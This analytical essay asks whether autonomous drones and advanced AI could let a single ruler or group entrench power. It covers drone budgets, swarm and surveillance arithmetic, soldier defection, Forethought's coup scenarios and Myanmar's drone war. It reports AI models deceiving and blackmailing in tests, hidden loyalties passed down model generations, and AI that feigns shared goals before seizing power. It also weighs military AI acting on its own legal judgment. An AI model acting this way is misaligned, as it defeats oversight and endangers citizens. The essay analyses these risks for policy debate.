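In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $75 billion for drones and defences against them, including $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had received $225.9 million the year before (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask*, 2026). The group could take up to five years to spend the money (Task & Purpose, *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*). But Smith (2026), in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*, reports that much of the drone money depends on a separate budget bill that leading senators oppose. As of mid-October, Congress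 had not approved the funding (UA.News, *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*).

In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), but Congress must consent to its creation.

The American programme most relevant to swarms is software called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. It is supposed to let one operator direct many different drones, vehicles and boats by stating a goal in ordinary language. If it works, one person could do what now takes many pilots. The Pentagon has offered up to $100 million in prizes and is testing companies' versions with operators in the field, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. The Pentagon will publish the results when the competition ends.

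China publishes no separate budget for military drones, so outsiders have to judge its programmes from factories, exhibitions and state media. In 2020 the state-owned electronics company CETC showed a truck that can launch 48 small attack drones from tubes. In December 2025 China first flew the Jiu Tian, a 16-tonne drone that its makers say can carry and release about 100 smaller ones in flight. Neither demonstration shows how the drones would perform against jamming or interceptors. China's clearest advantage is its drone industry. The Chinese company DJI makes most of the world's consumer drones, including the Mavics that Ukrainian soldiers use, and China has restricted sales of important drone parts to Ukraine.

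### Amodei's swarm

Amodei imagines a swarm of millions or billions of drones, each controlled locally by AI, which goes far beyond these programmes. Such a swarm depends on what he calls "powerful AI", a system more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Defeating any army would take far fewer drones than following every citizen.

At Ukraine's rough rate of 18 drones per casualty, putting an army of 1.3 million soldiers out of action would take about 23 million drones, or three to four years of Ukraine's planned output. A large industrial state could readily build that many. Transporting them would be harder, since FPV drones fly only tens of kilometres. To attack another continent, a country would have to bring them by ship or aircraft, which the defender could sink or shoot down while also building drones of its own.

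Amodei responds to that last problem by arguing that defensive drones would be good enough only if the defender had comparable AI. He expects the leading country's AI to improve its drones, speed up their manufacture and make them harder to jam, while also helping to design the next generation of AI. The war in Ukraine is not a test of his view, because neither side has such a lead, but it does show that a moderate advantage in numbers is not enough.

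He also considers whether a country facing the swarm could deter an attack by threatening to use nuclear weapons, and he is not sure it could. AI might find the submarines that carry the missiles or disable the satellites that warn of an attack, or a country might fall to surveillance and propaganda without any clear moment to retaliate. He presents these as possibilities, and nobody has shown that AI can do any of them. A government would have to be very confident that AI could before it attacked.

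It is also unclear how the AI would fit on the drone. The most capable models run on data-centre chips that can draw 700 watts each, while a small camera drone uses about 100 watts to hover. Ukrainian engineers therefore use small models on cheap chips. A swarm could get its instructions from a data centre by radio, but an enemy could jam the signal. Amodei's local control requires either much more efficient chips or much smaller models that are still very capable. Both may come, given how quickly AI has improved.

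Following every citizen would take far more drones. Suppose a small drone can fly for 30 minutes and then needs 60 minutes to charge. It is in the air a third of the time, so keeping one above a person at all times takes three drones. Covering the roughly 343 million people in the United States would take about 1.03 billion.

The real number would be higher because each drone would also have to fly to its target and back to the charger. If each trip took five minutes, the drone would follow the person for only 20 of every 90 minutes, and the fleet would need 1.54 billion drones. Even without those trips, the fleet would make 16.5 billion flights a day. If one in 100,000 ended in a crash, 165,000 drones would crash every day. Manhattan has about 28,000 residents per square kilometre, so if everyone were outside and all the drones flew at the same height, they would be about six metres apart.

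Wear would be a bigger problem than crashes. Each drone would fly 16 times a day, so even if it lasted 1,000 flights, which is generous for a small battery, the government would have to replace the whole fleet about every two months. That is 6 billion drones a year, 750 times the number of FPV drones Ukraine says it can build, and at $500 each they would cost $3 trillion. Electricity is less of a problem. With 343 million drones in the air at 100 watts each, the swarm would use about 34 gigawatts, roughly 7 per cent of average US power generation. Building a billion small electronic devices a year is also possible, since manufacturers already sell more than a billion smartphones a year.

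Keeping drones over everyone at all times is physically possible, but it would be an extremely expensive way to control a country, and a ruler has much cheaper options.

| What the drones do | Drones needed for the United States |
|---|---|
| Follow everyone, with 30-minute flights and 60-minute charging | 1.03 billion |
| Follow everyone, with two-hour flights and 30-minute charging | 430 million |
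| Follow one person in 1,000, with 30-minute flights and 60-minute charging | 1.03 million |
| Wait at stations within 2 kilometres of any place in a city or town | 265,000 |

Better batteries help least, because even a drone that never landed could follow only one person at a time. Choosing whom to follow helps much more. Following one person in 1,000 would cover 343,000 people, enough to include many judges, journalists, officers and protest organisers.

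Fixed cameras and phones can provide most of the surveillance, so drones don't need to follow anyone and can wait on rooftops, using almost no power. A drone that flies at 80 kilometres an hour covers 2 kilometres in 90 seconds. If each station served points up to 2 kilometres away, it would cover a little over 10 square kilometres. Covering the roughly 275,000 square kilometres of urban land in the United States would take about 26,500 stations, with ten drones at each.

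The resulting 265,000 drones are not many more than the Pentagon intends to buy for its soldiers, so the number of drones is no real obstacle to threatening people quickly in every American city. The ruler would still have to know whom to threaten and where they were, and a drone at the window cannot easily reach someone in an inner room. But he might not need to reach many people, since the strikes in Pakistan and Yemen suggest that fear of drones spreads well beyond the people attacked.

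### When the software is wrong

A swarm that chose its own targets would sometimes attack the wrong people. Software that can tell a person from a truck can't necessarily tell a fighter from a farmer with a shovel, or recognize that a soldier is trying to surrender. Even if armed drones watching 343 million people 24 hours a day made only one wrongful attack per 10 million person-hours, they would attack about 820 innocent people a day. A human check before each attack could catch many of these mistakes, but attacks would then depend again on people who might refuse to approve them.

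Armies can keep the software accurate only by constantly retraining it. CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers have to keep updating their models with new battlefield data because the enemy changes its decoys and camouflage. If an enemy finds a disguise that works against one drone, it will probably work against every drone running the same software until engineers correct the fault. Human pilots would be less likely to all make the same mistake.

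Weather also limits drones. Rain and fog obscure the camera's view, strong wind pushes small drones off course, and cold drains their batteries. CSIS mentions sensors that fail in harsh weather. A ruler who depended on small drones would have less control during a storm, though people would also find it harder to gather.

The AI's own behaviour is harder to allow for. According to Anews, whoever activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, and AI can make the weapon's behaviour harder to predict. Amodei's essay says that AI models have already engaged in deception and blackmail, among other things, in tests, and that training them is more like growing something than building it. A ruler with the swarm Amodei imagines would be trusting such a model with most of the country's weapons, and if it disobeyed, he might have no other force strong enough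 to stop it.

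## Whether a ruler could do without the cooperation of soldiers and officials

A soldier can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and if enough soldiers refuse, the ruler who gave the order may fall. The fourth premise of the entrenchment argument is that a single authority could watch people and use force against them with only a few helpers. Many writers consider this the most important change AI would bring. Whether they are right depends on how much such refusals have restrained rulers so far, and on who could still refuse if machines did the soldiers' work.

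### Why rulers have needed cooperation

*Military protester relations*, a paper on soldiers who face mostly unarmed crowds, uses examples from six countries, including China in 1989, Serbia in 2000 and Burma in 2021. In China and Burma, soldiers killed many protesters and the government survived. In Serbia, security forces refused to shoot, and President Slobodan Milošević lost power (Chenoweth 2020, *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*). Soldiers can also disobey less openly. Nepstad (2013), in *Civil Resistance and Military Dynamics*, describes responses that range from shirking to desertion and mutiny. A soldier can shirk by deliberately aiming too high, which his commander may never notice.

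Officials can obstruct a ruler by working slowly or insisting on the correct paperwork. When Wolfgang Kapp and a group of officers seized Berlin in March 1920, many civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank would not pay him without a proper signature, and workers went on strike across Germany. Kapp gave up after four days. ICNC's *Civil Resistance Against Coups* (2017) advises opponents of a coup to mobilise widely and refuse to recognise the new authority, and to worry less about defending any particular building.

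A ruler can respond to a refusal by looking for someone more obedient. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general resigned, his deputy also refused, and the third-ranking official carried out the order. The refusals still helped cause the outcry that led to Nixon's resignation ten months later.

Leaders of a coup need cooperation of a different kind, because they have to win over officers who have not yet chosen a side. *Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, is based on 300 hours of interviews with participants and data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. Many of the officers he interviewed had lived through coups in Ghana. According to War on the Rocks, most of them told him their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They wanted to protect themselves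 and their soldiers, so they joined whichever side they thought would win.

Singh therefore describes a coup as a *coordination game*, a situation in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. Suppose an officer expects ten years in prison if he joins a coup that fails, and five if he opposes one that succeeds. He will join if he thinks the chance of success is above two-thirds. If the plotters seize the radio station and announce that the army is with them, they may raise his estimate from 50 to 70 per cent. If enough officers believe the announcement, it becomes true, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. The review also reports that plotters of higher rank succeed more often.

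An autonomous drone would obey whoever its software recognised as its commander, without first estimating whether that person was likely to win. Plotters who controlled enough drones would need to win over fewer officers, and could use the drones to convince the rest that resistance was hopeless.

### What happens when security forces defect

The best-known statistics on disobedience come from Stephan and Chenoweth, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008). They compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. They counted a defection only if security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale. They report that defections made nonviolent campaigns 46 times more likely to succeed, but they found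 no significant effect for violent campaigns.

The figure of 46 applies to the ratio of successes to failures, not to the chance of success. If 40 per cent of campaigns without defections succeed, there are two successes for every three failures. Multiplying that ratio by 46 gives about 31 successes for every failure, a success rate of 97 per cent. Success would then be about 2.4 times as likely with defections, which is still a very large effect. The estimate rests on only 94 campaigns, so its exact size is uncertain.

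It is also unclear how much of the effect is causal, because the data do not show whether soldiers defected before or after a campaign began to win. If officers join the side they expect to win, as Singh found, some defections result from success. And 48 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns had no large-scale defections. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that officials or other civilians may have withdrawn their support instead, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989. A ruler who automated his army but still needed those civilians would remain vulnerable to them.

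Critics have mostly questioned whether nonviolence explains why campaigns succeed. In *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021) discuss the work of Alexei Anisin, who added campaigns from the 1800s and separated peaceful campaigns from those involving rioting or violent self-defence. He found that peaceful campaigns succeeded less often than Stephan and Chenoweth had claimed, and that campaigns with some unarmed violence did better. Onken and her colleagues object that he classed Madagascar's 1991 to 1993 campaign as unarmed violence although only 2 per cent of its 147 recorded events involved throwing rocks. They give more weight to Dahl and colleagues' argument that movements with wide support are more likely to choose nonviolence, so their support may explain both the choice and the success. None of these criticisms suggests that rulers can survive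 without obedient forces.

Rulers have, however, become better at surviving protest. According to Chenoweth, the success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell from 65 per cent in the 1990s to less than 34 per cent after 2010. Chenoweth mainly blames the movements, which have become smaller (average peak participation fell from 2.7 to 1.3 per cent of the population) and rely too much on street demonstrations and too little on strikes. Governments have also adapted, and an article in Waging Nonviolence (2017) lists "reinforcing the loyalty of elites" among their methods. So a ruler can already reduce the risk of defection considerably without robots.

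A ruler who depends on people cannot eliminate the risk that they will disobey. Nennstiel (2025) groups the influences on disobedience into the character of the security forces, their relations with the government and with the resistance, and the wider context. Protesters can try to change some of these, for example by making soldiers fear a later trial or offering deserters a place to hide. Drones have no family ties to protesters and cannot fear punishment, so such efforts could influence only the people who command or maintain the drones.

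### Three ways to replace human loyalty

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed argument that AI could remove this check. It assumes AI systems that surpass the best human experts in weapons design, strategy and hacking, and can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. No such systems existed when the report came out, but the researchers said that many people in the field thought them plausible within five or ten years.

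A leader might openly obtain machines that are loyal to him. In one scenario described by researchers, an army rushes to replace soldiers with robots because war seems close. The head of state is also commander-in-chief, so he has a respectable reason to insist that the robots obey him. Their developers train them to follow both him and the law, but do not specify which takes priority. If he later orders the robots to surround parliament and claims that this is legal, they may do it, even though nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them.

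The loyalty might instead be secret. The head of an AI company could replace his employees with obedient AI systems and tell them to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation. Each generation would pass it on, until the company's AI was designing weapons for the army. The generals would believe they commanded the drones until the company's head gave a different order. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until a chosen moment, but Forethought says such deception was basic and easy to detect in April 2025. For the plot to work, inspectors would have to miss the hidden loyalty every time, which could happen if the company had much better AI than they did. Such a gap is one of Forethought's main concerns.

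A small group with exclusive access to the most powerful AI might be able to hack the army's drones, disabling some and using the others, even if none had been built to obey it. If one company's AI had designed most of the drones, they might share flaws, so finding a few could give the group control of the majority. The group could also build weapons secretly in automated factories, which today would take too many workers to hide.

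Exclusive access could also help plotters win over human officers. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers consult the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it and have it tell all these officers at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This is what Singh calls "making a fact", done through an adviser that is much more persuasive than a radio broadcast.

Plotters would not need to control the whole army. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions if the plotters could keep other units from intervening. This is hard to do. In September 2015, Burkina Faso's presidential guard, a force of about 1,300, detained the president and took over the capital. Crowds resisted, the regular army marched on the city, and the coup collapsed within about a week. Appeals from the crowd would not have swayed a guard of autonomous drones, but the guard would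 still have had to deter or defeat the army.

Officials may be easier to replace than soldiers, because much government work is paperwork and needs no robots. Forethought notes that governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack staff. With cheap AI workers, a president could have every opponent's tax returns and building permits checked for violations while leaving his supporters alone. He could also replace officials who might refuse to help, including those who run elections. Replacing the officials whom China sent into homes in Xinjiang, however, would take robots or much more intrusive sensors.

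### Holding a capital city

Amodei made a similar argument during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. The company had refused to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that attack without human oversight. In a CBS interview at the end of February, excerpted in WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails*, he worried about armies of drones or robots "where there aren't human soldiers to make the decisions about who to target". In March, Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026) paraphrased his warning that one leader could in theory command 10 million autonomous drones. Soldiers, by contrast, can question or refuse unlawful orders, he said.

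Ukraine could build 10 million drones in about 17 months at the rate it plans for 2026, so that number is realistic. The idea that one person could control them all is speculative.

A rough calculation for one city shows how many helpers a ruler might do without. All the numbers are assumptions, chosen for simplicity. The city has 5 million people. The ruler wants to guard 200 places, such as ministries, bridges and television stations, and to be able to confront ten large crowds at once. Everyone works eight-hour shifts without days off, so staffing a post around the clock takes three people.

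- With conventional troops, he needs 30 soldiers at each place and 400 for each crowd. That makes 10,000 on duty and 30,000 in all, plus one support worker for every three soldiers.
- With drones, he keeps five small armed drones over each place and 100 over each crowd, or 2,000 in the air. One technician on duty looks after four of them, and 200 engineers run the software and the radio network.
- A remotely piloted drone needs one pilot on duty. One supervisor on duty can direct 100 autonomous drones.
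- Drones cannot search a flat or occupy a building, so in both cases he also keeps 1,000 soldiers on duty, with the same ratio of support workers.

| People needed | Conventional troops | Remotely piloted drones | Autonomous drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers on the ground | 30,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Pilots or supervisors | 0 | 6,000 | 60 |
| Support workers and technicians | 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
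| Engineers | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 40,000 | 11,700 | 5,760 |

On these assumptions, most of the reduction in personnel comes from using drones at all, and making them autonomous then halves the number of people still needed. Large drones would reduce personnel much less, since each Reaper patrol takes nearly 200 people. The remotely piloted force includes 9,000 people who might personally have to shoot someone, while the autonomous force includes 3,060 who might have to shoot or authorise an attack.

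The weakest assumption is that five drones can do the work of 30 soldiers. If the ruler still needed half of the original soldiers, the autonomous force would have 21,760 people. If robots could do all the work on the ground and all the repairs, only the 260 supervisors and engineers would remain. Autonomous weapons would therefore reduce a ruler's need for cooperation much more if machines could also search, arrest, guard and repair.

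Even 5,760 people are much easier to choose for their loyalty than 40,000. A ruler could recruit that many from his home region or his party and pay them very well. But he would run the same risk as the presidential guard in Burkina Faso, since a small force can control a capital only if no larger force retakes it.

### Who could still refuse

The table leaves out everyone who builds the drones and supplies their electricity. If these drones charge and wear out like those in the earlier estimate for following every American, keeping 2,000 in the air takes 6,000, and the ruler has to replace 96 a day. A stockpile of about 17,600 spares would last six months, so a strike at the drone factory would not protect protesters facing the drones tomorrow, whereas a soldier's refusal protects them at once. A strike at a power station could take effect sooner than one at the factory, but it would also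 cut off hospitals and homes, and the ruler could charge his drones from generators.

Dependence on workers therefore limits how long a ruler can last more than it limits his ability to seize power. Forethought replies that even this limit could disappear, because robots might eventually replace the workers as well. It cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 after mass production. The robots would also have to be able to do work such as repairing power lines, which Forethought acknowledges would take significant technical progress. For a time, a ruler may have armed machines but still need people to run the power grid, and a general strike like the one against Kapp could still hurt him.

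Engineers would gain some of the influence that soldiers lost. A soldier who refuses to fire takes away one rifle, but an engineer who secretly tampers with a software update might disable every drone in the city or hand them all to a rival. A ruler could pay 200 engineers well and watch them closely. Even so, a handful of people close to him would be more of a threat than before he replaced soldiers with drones, though he would have less to fear from the public.

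Central command creates a similar danger. In an ordinary army, a plotter who captures the president's office still has to persuade the officers to follow him. If the drones obey anyone with the right codes, stealing the codes may be enough. Rulers afraid of coups have traditionally kept separate forces that could fight one another. A ruler could divide his drones among several commanders in the same way, but each commander could then refuse an order or plot against him. Forethought recommends dividing command for this reason.

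Hacking and theft would make a ruler less secure but would not necessarily make the country freer, because whoever took the drones would have the same power over everyone else. The weakness of central command is therefore a good reason to doubt that one person would keep power, but it gives little reason to expect that the power would be broken up.

The AI might also have aims of its own. Amodei told CBS that the systems of the time were "nowhere near reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. Forethought thinks that coup leaders using AI that only pretended to share their goals might well succeed for a while, until the AI seized power for itself. A careful ruler who understood this would hesitate to give up his soldiers, though one who feared they were about to overthrow him might take the risk.

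### Whether the machines should refuse

If AI replaces soldiers, it could be trained to refuse orders that a good soldier would refuse. Forethought proposes that military AI should obey the law and reject orders to break it. More tentatively, it suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens at home, so that only human soldiers could act against a domestic uprising. Under that rule, a ruler who wanted to crush protests would still need people willing to do it.

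Armies have reasons to dislike military AI that refuses illegal orders. According to Forethought, they have so far designed military AI to follow instructions and left human operators to ensure that its use is legal. If a weapon wrongly classified a lawful order as illegal, its refusal could lose a battle, and an enemy might learn to trick it into refusing. The law may also be unclear in a crisis. If a president and the highest court each accuse the other of breaking the constitution, the AI has to obey one of them or neither.

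Forethought examines three ways of settling such cases and finds a danger in each. The AI could follow the intentions of the people who wrote its rules, but that would give those people enormous power. It could predict how a court or special committee would rule, but a committee it always deferred to could stage a coup. It could rely on its own reading of the rules, but then it might accept an unforeseen loophole. The report recommends testing the rules and the AI on a huge number of difficult cases in advance, but does not choose among the three approaches.

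A drone that refuses to fire on parliament leaves people to settle the dispute, but one that arrests the president on its own legal reasoning is taking part in a coup, even if that reasoning is good. Limiting military AI to refusal avoids that danger, though it might leave the weapons idle when a legitimate government needed them against armed plotters. Forethought's proposed emergency switch, which would let people turn the weapons off remotely, has the same drawback, because plotters could use it to disarm the government.

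The ban on firing at citizens is simpler than a general duty to judge whether orders are legal, so inspectors could test compliance more easily. But it would not protect people in other countries, so an authority that wanted to dominate the world could respect the ban and still use autonomous weapons against them.

A leader might also have the AI's refusals removed. Forethought replies that this would often require help from others, such as the company that supplies the AI, and that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. This is a good argument for installing such safeguards in a democracy before anyone wants to remove them. It applies much less to an established dictator, who could order weapons built without them.

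## Whether one authority could keep these tools to itself

The fifth premise of the entrenchment argument is that a single authority could deny equal tools to its rivals. Small drones are the hardest tools to deny, because rebels can buy them in shops. But only a few companies and countries can produce the most advanced chips or large satellite networks.

### Armed groups with drones

ACLED, an organisation that records political violence, counted 469 armed groups that had used drones over five years, according to Dutch Caribbean News' *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?* The groups include rebels, militias, gangs and cartels. In Colombia, ACLED recorded one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025. The country's defence ministry counted 333 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026).

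Many such attacks do little harm. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises a study that attributes 221 armed drone attacks in Mexico between 2021 and 2025 to cartels and other criminal groups. Only 27 of the attacks killed anyone, and 77 people died in all.

Some groups in West Africa are more capable. Lyammouri and Milnes (2026) analysed 245 strikes and found four groups operating armed drones across Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger and Nigeria. They also report a swarm of 25 drones that belonged to no state. They think a strike reflects months or years of preparation, so a group that buys a drone today may need a long time to learn to use it well.

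AI models can spread similarly. Anyone with a suitable computer can run an open model offline, and its maker cannot switch it off. Lyammouri claims, according to Dutch Caribbean News, that armed groups in the Sahel use offline AI to write training material and help drones avoid jamming. Epoch AI estimated that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, these groups won't have to wait long for better models.

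Small states can also buy larger aircraft. Turkey has sold its TB2 armed drone to more than 30 countries, including Mali and Burkina Faso.

In late 2024, Syrian rebels used home-made drones in the offensive that overthrew President Bashar al-Assad's government in less than two weeks. Much of Assad's army stopped fighting, however, so it is unclear how much the drones contributed.

### The war in Myanmar

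Myanmar offers a longer test, in which the rebels had drones first and the government then caught up. After the army seized power in February 2021 and killed hundreds of protesters, new armed groups formed and allied with ethnic armies that had fought the government for decades. They faced about 350,000 troops with jets and artillery (Arnold 2026, *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight*). The new groups struggled to get rifles, but they could buy Chinese farm drones and drop mortar rounds from them. ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) dates their first reported drone attack to December 2021.

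The rebels made their largest gains after October 2023, when three ethnic armies launched an offensive called Operation 1027. Arnold writes that it probably involved dropping more than 20,000 bombs on army positions, many of them fortified hilltops and garrisons that the rebels had previously lacked the firepower to take. By the end of 2024 the resistance had seized over 40 per cent of the country. Drones were only one reason, since the army was also exhausted and the three ethnic armies coordinated well and used captured artillery in their next attacks.

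The army then copied its enemies, buying 2,000 to 3,000 farm drones from China in mid-2024 and creating a drone directorate that same year with Chinese and Russian help. It also put better jammers in almost all its major bases. According to ACLED, these have a range of up to 1,000 metres and block four frequency channels, while most rebel drones use only three. One small rebel group lost seven drones to jammers and went back to fighting on the ground.

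In November 2024, China also began blocking exports of drone parts to the rebels, as the army's government had asked it to do that September. A farm drone that cost about $3,000 in 2023 cost $6,250 by mid-2025, though inflation and a falling currency contributed to the increase.

By mid-2025 ACLED had recorded more than 2,100 drone strikes by Myanmar's resistance since the coup and 570 by the army. Both figures are undercounts, because ACLED counts several strikes on one place in one day as a single event and leaves out strikes during battles. The balance later shifted toward the army. In a count that ended on 25 February 2026, Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* (2026) attributed 40 strikes to the army and 12 to the People's Defence Forces, the main new rebel groups.

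The army has retaken some territory, but much less than it lost. ISP-Myanmar's *Nine Percent of Lost Territories Recaptured by the MAF* (2026) reports that the army had retaken 22 of 101 lost towns by June 2026, 19 by force and three through Chinese mediation. These make up 8.86 per cent of the lost territory, or about 24,000 square kilometres, which implies a total loss of some 272,000 square kilometres. That is about 40 per cent of the country, which agrees with Arnold's figure. Other counts of the recaptured towns range from 17, in Myanmar Peace Monitor's *The Junta’s Campaign to Recapture Resistance-Controlled Towns*, to about 27, an ACLED figure that DVB (2026) reports.

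It is hard to say how much of this recovery the army owes to drones, because it also began conscription in 2024 and sent more than 70,000 new soldiers into its offensives. DVB's *Changing Conflict Dynamics in Myanmar* (2026) reports that air strikes, mostly by planes and helicopters, reached their highest level in 2025. In April 2026 rebels gave up the town of Falam after a six-month assault with hundreds of air strikes. They told Al Jazeera that they had run out of bullets (*Air raids, conscripts and China*), so drones alone would not have let them hold the town.

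Narang (2025), a retired Indian brigadier, writes that the rebels tried to get round the jammers with drones that trail optical fibre, while Arnold says they did not switch to them. If some groups did, the drones did not stop the army's advance.

Both sides in Myanmar's war are still adapting. In September 2026, Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region* reported that a rebel army was bringing down military drones near a besieged base. The same month, rebel drones reached a heavily guarded air base near Mandalay and closed the airport at the same site, though AP's *Myanmar resistance group says it hit a military air base* found no immediate evidence of damage. Reuters' *Myanmar military strikes central heartland to crush resistance* describes the military still attacking on several fronts.

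Myanmar's rulers have never been able to keep drones from their opponents. They recovered by getting more drones of their own and making the rebels' drones less useful, and they needed foreign help for both. China had more control over who could buy drones than the army or the rebels did, so the army's advantage depends partly on China's continued support.

### Hiding, finding and the cost of defence

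A drone can hit only what it or someone else has found, so people respond to drones by hiding. Lawfare traces this "hider-finder" competition between aircraft and air defences to the 1960s. A radar finds aircraft by sending out radio waves, which also reveal where the radar is, so its crew may switch it on only briefly and then move it. Pilots may fly low or jam the radar. Success depends on training and using many kinds of equipment together.

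In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) argued that drones had not changed this contest. They wrote that drones are vulnerable to attack, need costly equipment and trained operators, and achieve little against an enemy that hides well. Their evidence came from wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, a region Armenia and Azerbaijan fought over in 2020. In an earlier paper on the same wars, Calcara, Gilli and Gilli (2021) concluded that drones had not favoured the attacker, narrowed the gap between strong and weak, or replaced close combat.

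The fighting since then supports the first conclusion. War Room (2026), a US Army War College publication, argues that Ukraine's drones brought no decisive strategic advantage because Russia built up its own arsenal. Drones have also made movement near the front so dangerous that they help defenders at least as much as attackers.

Operation 1027 shows that cheap drones can help a weaker force win a great deal of territory before its enemy adapts, but the advantage may not last. According to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, Russia quickly copied Ukraine's use of cheap commercial drones, but Ukraine could not fully match Russia's specialised military ones. Similarly, Myanmar's army could buy the same farm drones as the rebels, while the rebels could not buy jets or the best jammers. When both sides can get the cheap weapons, the side with more money and better suppliers regains much of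 its advantage.

The third conclusion has held up least well. The best-known drones in the three earlier wars were fairly large aircraft, and armies had few of them. Ukraine now uses millions of small drones, and by its own figures they do most of the damage to Russian forces. But soldiers still have to take and hold ground in Ukraine and Myanmar.

Defence can also be cheaper than attack. A Patriot interceptor missile costs around $4 million, perhaps a hundred times as much as the long-range attack drone it might shoot down, but an interceptor drone that costs a few thousand dollars is cheaper than the attack drone. A jammer can stop one radio-controlled drone after another.

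How well an army can defend against rebel drones depends heavily on how many places it has to protect. Rebels in Myanmar wait for supply helicopters near isolated army posts, where the landing sites are easy to predict. *Myanmar's resistance is hunting junta helicopters at the landing zone* (Midgard OSINT Review, 2026) points out that a drone costing a few hundred dollars only has to reach the rotor. The newsletter reports low confidence in each damage claim but higher confidence in the overall pattern. An army can jam drones around its headquarters more easily than at every place where a helicopter might land.

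Much smaller drones could make defence harder still. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, calculate that one deadly beetle-sized drone for each person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. They mistakenly give each drone's box, measuring 4 by 4 by 2 centimetres, a volume of 16 cubic centimetres rather than 32. With the correct volume, 8.2 billion drones would still just about fill their example hangar. Finding each person and getting such a tiny drone within range would be harder.

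Cheap attack drones can endanger whoever holds power. Rebels can use them to kill a ruler or ground his helicopters, but they still have to govern the country, and their rivals can buy the same drones.

### Chips, models and satellites

Other tools are much easier to restrict. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips used to train AI, and only a few companies can afford to train the leading models. SpaceX puts most of the world's satellites into orbit and owns more than half of those in operation. China builds most small drones and processes most of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of drone motors.

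An authority that controlled all of these could do much to disarm its rivals. But they now belong to companies in different countries, and those countries can retaliate against one another. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and China restricts exports of drone parts and rare earths.

Even China relies on imported rare earths. Myanmar supplied 57 per cent of its rare earth imports in 2024, according to Arnold. That year a rebel army captured a major production site there and interrupted the supply, though China found other sources in Myanmar.

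Chip controls also restrain some uses of AI much more than others. A country needs huge numbers of advanced chips to train a leading model or interpret the pictures from every street camera, but a cheap chip is enough to steer a small drone into a truck. DroneXL, a trade blog, reports that in January 2026 China's army showed one soldier directing 200 drones. The footage can't show how the drones would perform against jamming, but it suggests that American chip controls have not stopped China's work on drone swarms.

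### How a temporary lead could last

All the evidence so far comes from a world in which rivals usually have time to catch up. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could change that. They expect AI systems that can replace human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. If progress were ten times as fast as today, a group using open models four months behind the best would lag by more than three years of progress at today's pace. The companies that release open models might also stop doing so.

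Faster progress does not by itself make a lead grow. Suppose two countries have factories that build more factories, and each country's industry grows by 75 per cent every two years. If one country starts two years earlier, it will have 1.75 times as much industry as the other, and that ratio will stay the same.

The ratio does change if growth keeps accelerating. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with an economy whose size at time *t* is e^(t²). If one country is a single unit of time ahead of another on this curve, the ratio between their economies is

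e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1).

The leader's economy is about 20 times as large as the follower's at *t* = 1 and about 150 times as large at *t* = 2, even though the follower is still only one unit of time behind.

The formula assumes that the follower gains nothing from the leader's discoveries. In Ukraine and Myanmar, armies caught up by copying their enemies and buying from the same suppliers. A follower might also steal the leading AI model. The leader's growth could also slow, because mines and power stations take time to build. Whether a lead becomes permanent therefore depends on how long growth keeps accelerating and how well the leader keeps its secrets.

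A leader might also use its advantage to seize things that others cannot easily take back. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention scarce minerals, good sites for power stations, broad patents and influence over international rules. They compare this to Russia, which used better military technology to expand its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and still benefits from that land.

The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so the first country to build solar farms and factories in space could eventually have an economy far larger than everyone else's combined. It might do this without attacking anyone, because latecomers would have to launch everything out of the Earth's gravity while the leader could already build in space.

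This is still speculative, since nobody has built a factory in space that can make more factories. The first ones would depend on launch sites and control stations on Earth, which other countries could attack or sanction. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that clear international law against such exclusive grabs would make other countries more likely to intervene while they still could.

### Why nuclear weapons stand in the way

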